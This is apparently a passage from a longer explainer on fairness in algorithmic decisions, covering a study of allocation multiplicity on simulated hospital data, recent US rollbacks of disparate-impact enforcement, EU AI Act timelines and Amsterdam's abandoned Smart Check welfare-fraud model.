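A fair model may still be hard to find when an organisation has only a few places to offer. An employer with ten jobs and 25 qualified applicants can choose from more than 3.2 million groups of ten, all of which would fill the jobs equally well. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how many of these groups a set of equally good models would ever select. Three of the paper's four authors had earlier proposed allocating scarce places by lottery.

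The researchers used data modelled on the hospital records that revealed racial bias in the health-cost score. In each of 250 simulations, a hospital had 1,000 patients and could treat a tenth, a quarter or half of them. Patients qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic conditions in the coming year. The researchers produced equally good models in four ways, such as changing the training data or slightly altering a trained network. Each model selected the patients it scored highest.

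A large set of models can offer few distinct choices. In one test, 999 altered networks produced only 54 different lists of patients. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were on none of the lists. Several hospitals could each pick a different model from the set and still all turn away the same people.

The lists were also similar in how they treated Black and white patients. The researchers divided the average number of conditions among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio from any of the models was about 1.2. The researchers then built a list with just as many qualified patients but a ratio of about 0.9.

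The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers built the better list using knowledge of who would turn out to be ill, which no hospital has when it selects patients. The comparison therefore shows that the models lacked important information, but not that the hospital could have found the fairer list. Jain and colleagues similarly urge decision-makers to collect better information. Second, the ratio averages over everyone selected, so it can exceed 1 under a single standard if more Black patients are far above the cut-off. This is the same infra-marginality problem that affects error rates, but it occurs here in the health of the people selected.

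Jain and colleagues cite research showing that a model with a small disparity on test data can have a larger one when it is applied to new people. Searching through thousands of models makes this more likely, because some will have small disparities on the test data by chance. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model's disparity again, using data from people who were not part of the search.

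### What American law measures

American discrimination law mainly compares selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The bias audits that New York City has required for automated hiring tools since July 2023 also compare selection rates.

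The original loan model would fail the four-fifths test, because it approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. But a model can pass the test and still make very unequal errors. Suppose a model approves half of each group. In group A, it approves 300 of the 500 creditworthy people and 200 of the others. In group B, it approves 450 of the 500 creditworthy people and 50 of the others. The ratio is 1, but the model wrongly refuses 40% of creditworthy people in group A and 10% in group B. Errors usually come up in a case only at the second step, when the employer must show that its procedure predicts job performance.

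Federal agencies are now abandoning even the comparison of selection rates. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the department's argument that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. The department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

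The opinion would also weaken each step of the legal test. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, require proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and accept an alternative only if it served the employer equally well. Under a strict reading of that last condition, an employer could reject a much fairer model because it was half a point less accurate.

Former leaders of federal equal-opportunity agencies disagree with the opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the department relied on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

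Several agencies acted over the following months:

- In July, the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- On July 31, a rule took effect that removed the Uniform Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations. NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.
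- In August, the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports its argument that such cases exceed its authority.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule.

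None of these steps repeals the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it, though courts may come to accept the Justice Department's reading. The administration also wants to end a 60-year-old requirement for large employers to submit yearly figures on the make-up of their workforce, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). That could make all the measures harder to use, because calculating a gap in selections or errors requires data on groups.

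### What European law requires

Under European law, courts consider whether an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. They can use different kinds of evidence to decide, and there is no four-fifths rule.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare. Developers have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to reduce them. They must also document how accurate a system is for the groups it will be used on. But the Act doesn't set a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, and accuracy by group may not show the direction of the errors.

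These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, public bodies must choose their own measures under existing discrimination and data protection law. Amsterdam had already tried to do this with unusual care.

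### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. Lighthouse Reports and its partners obtained the code, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

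The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It gave each application a score and sent those that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

The choice of measure mattered from the start. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version, except for accuracy, which follows from them:

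| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy | 58% | 60% |

The model was almost equally accurate for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation were far more likely to face one than their Dutch counterparts. Among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants.

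The city decided to equalise the third measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and considered the share of flagged people more a measure of efficiency than of harm. But equalising the city's measure doesn't protect innocent people equally when base rates differ. In these data, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would still be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

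By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave less weight to applications that warranted investigation if they came from people with a non-Western nationality, and more weight if they came from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not warrant investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. In new tests, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

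But the correction widened the difference in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and it also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems show only that an imperfect model can't satisfy all the criteria when base rates differ. They don't show that every improvement on one measure makes another worse, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

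In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% is close to the true share, and the scores were accurate for the training data, an application at the 0.56 threshold had about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. By the cost formula, that threshold treats one missed case as about ten times as bad as one needless investigation, although the city had wanted to avoid needless investigations.

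Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier tests, the correction may have fitted the old data too closely, and chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged about 10% of applicants, a 22% difference between the sexes would be about 2 percentage points, within the margin of error of 3 points. If it wrongly flagged 30%, the difference would be about 6 points, clearly larger than the margin. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the calculations for Lighthouse Reports itself, and it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

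Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process, as the tests before the pilot had suggested.

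The city had also consulted its Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some of the data it had planned to use, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no choice of error measure could have resolved.

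When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to making the decisions. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.
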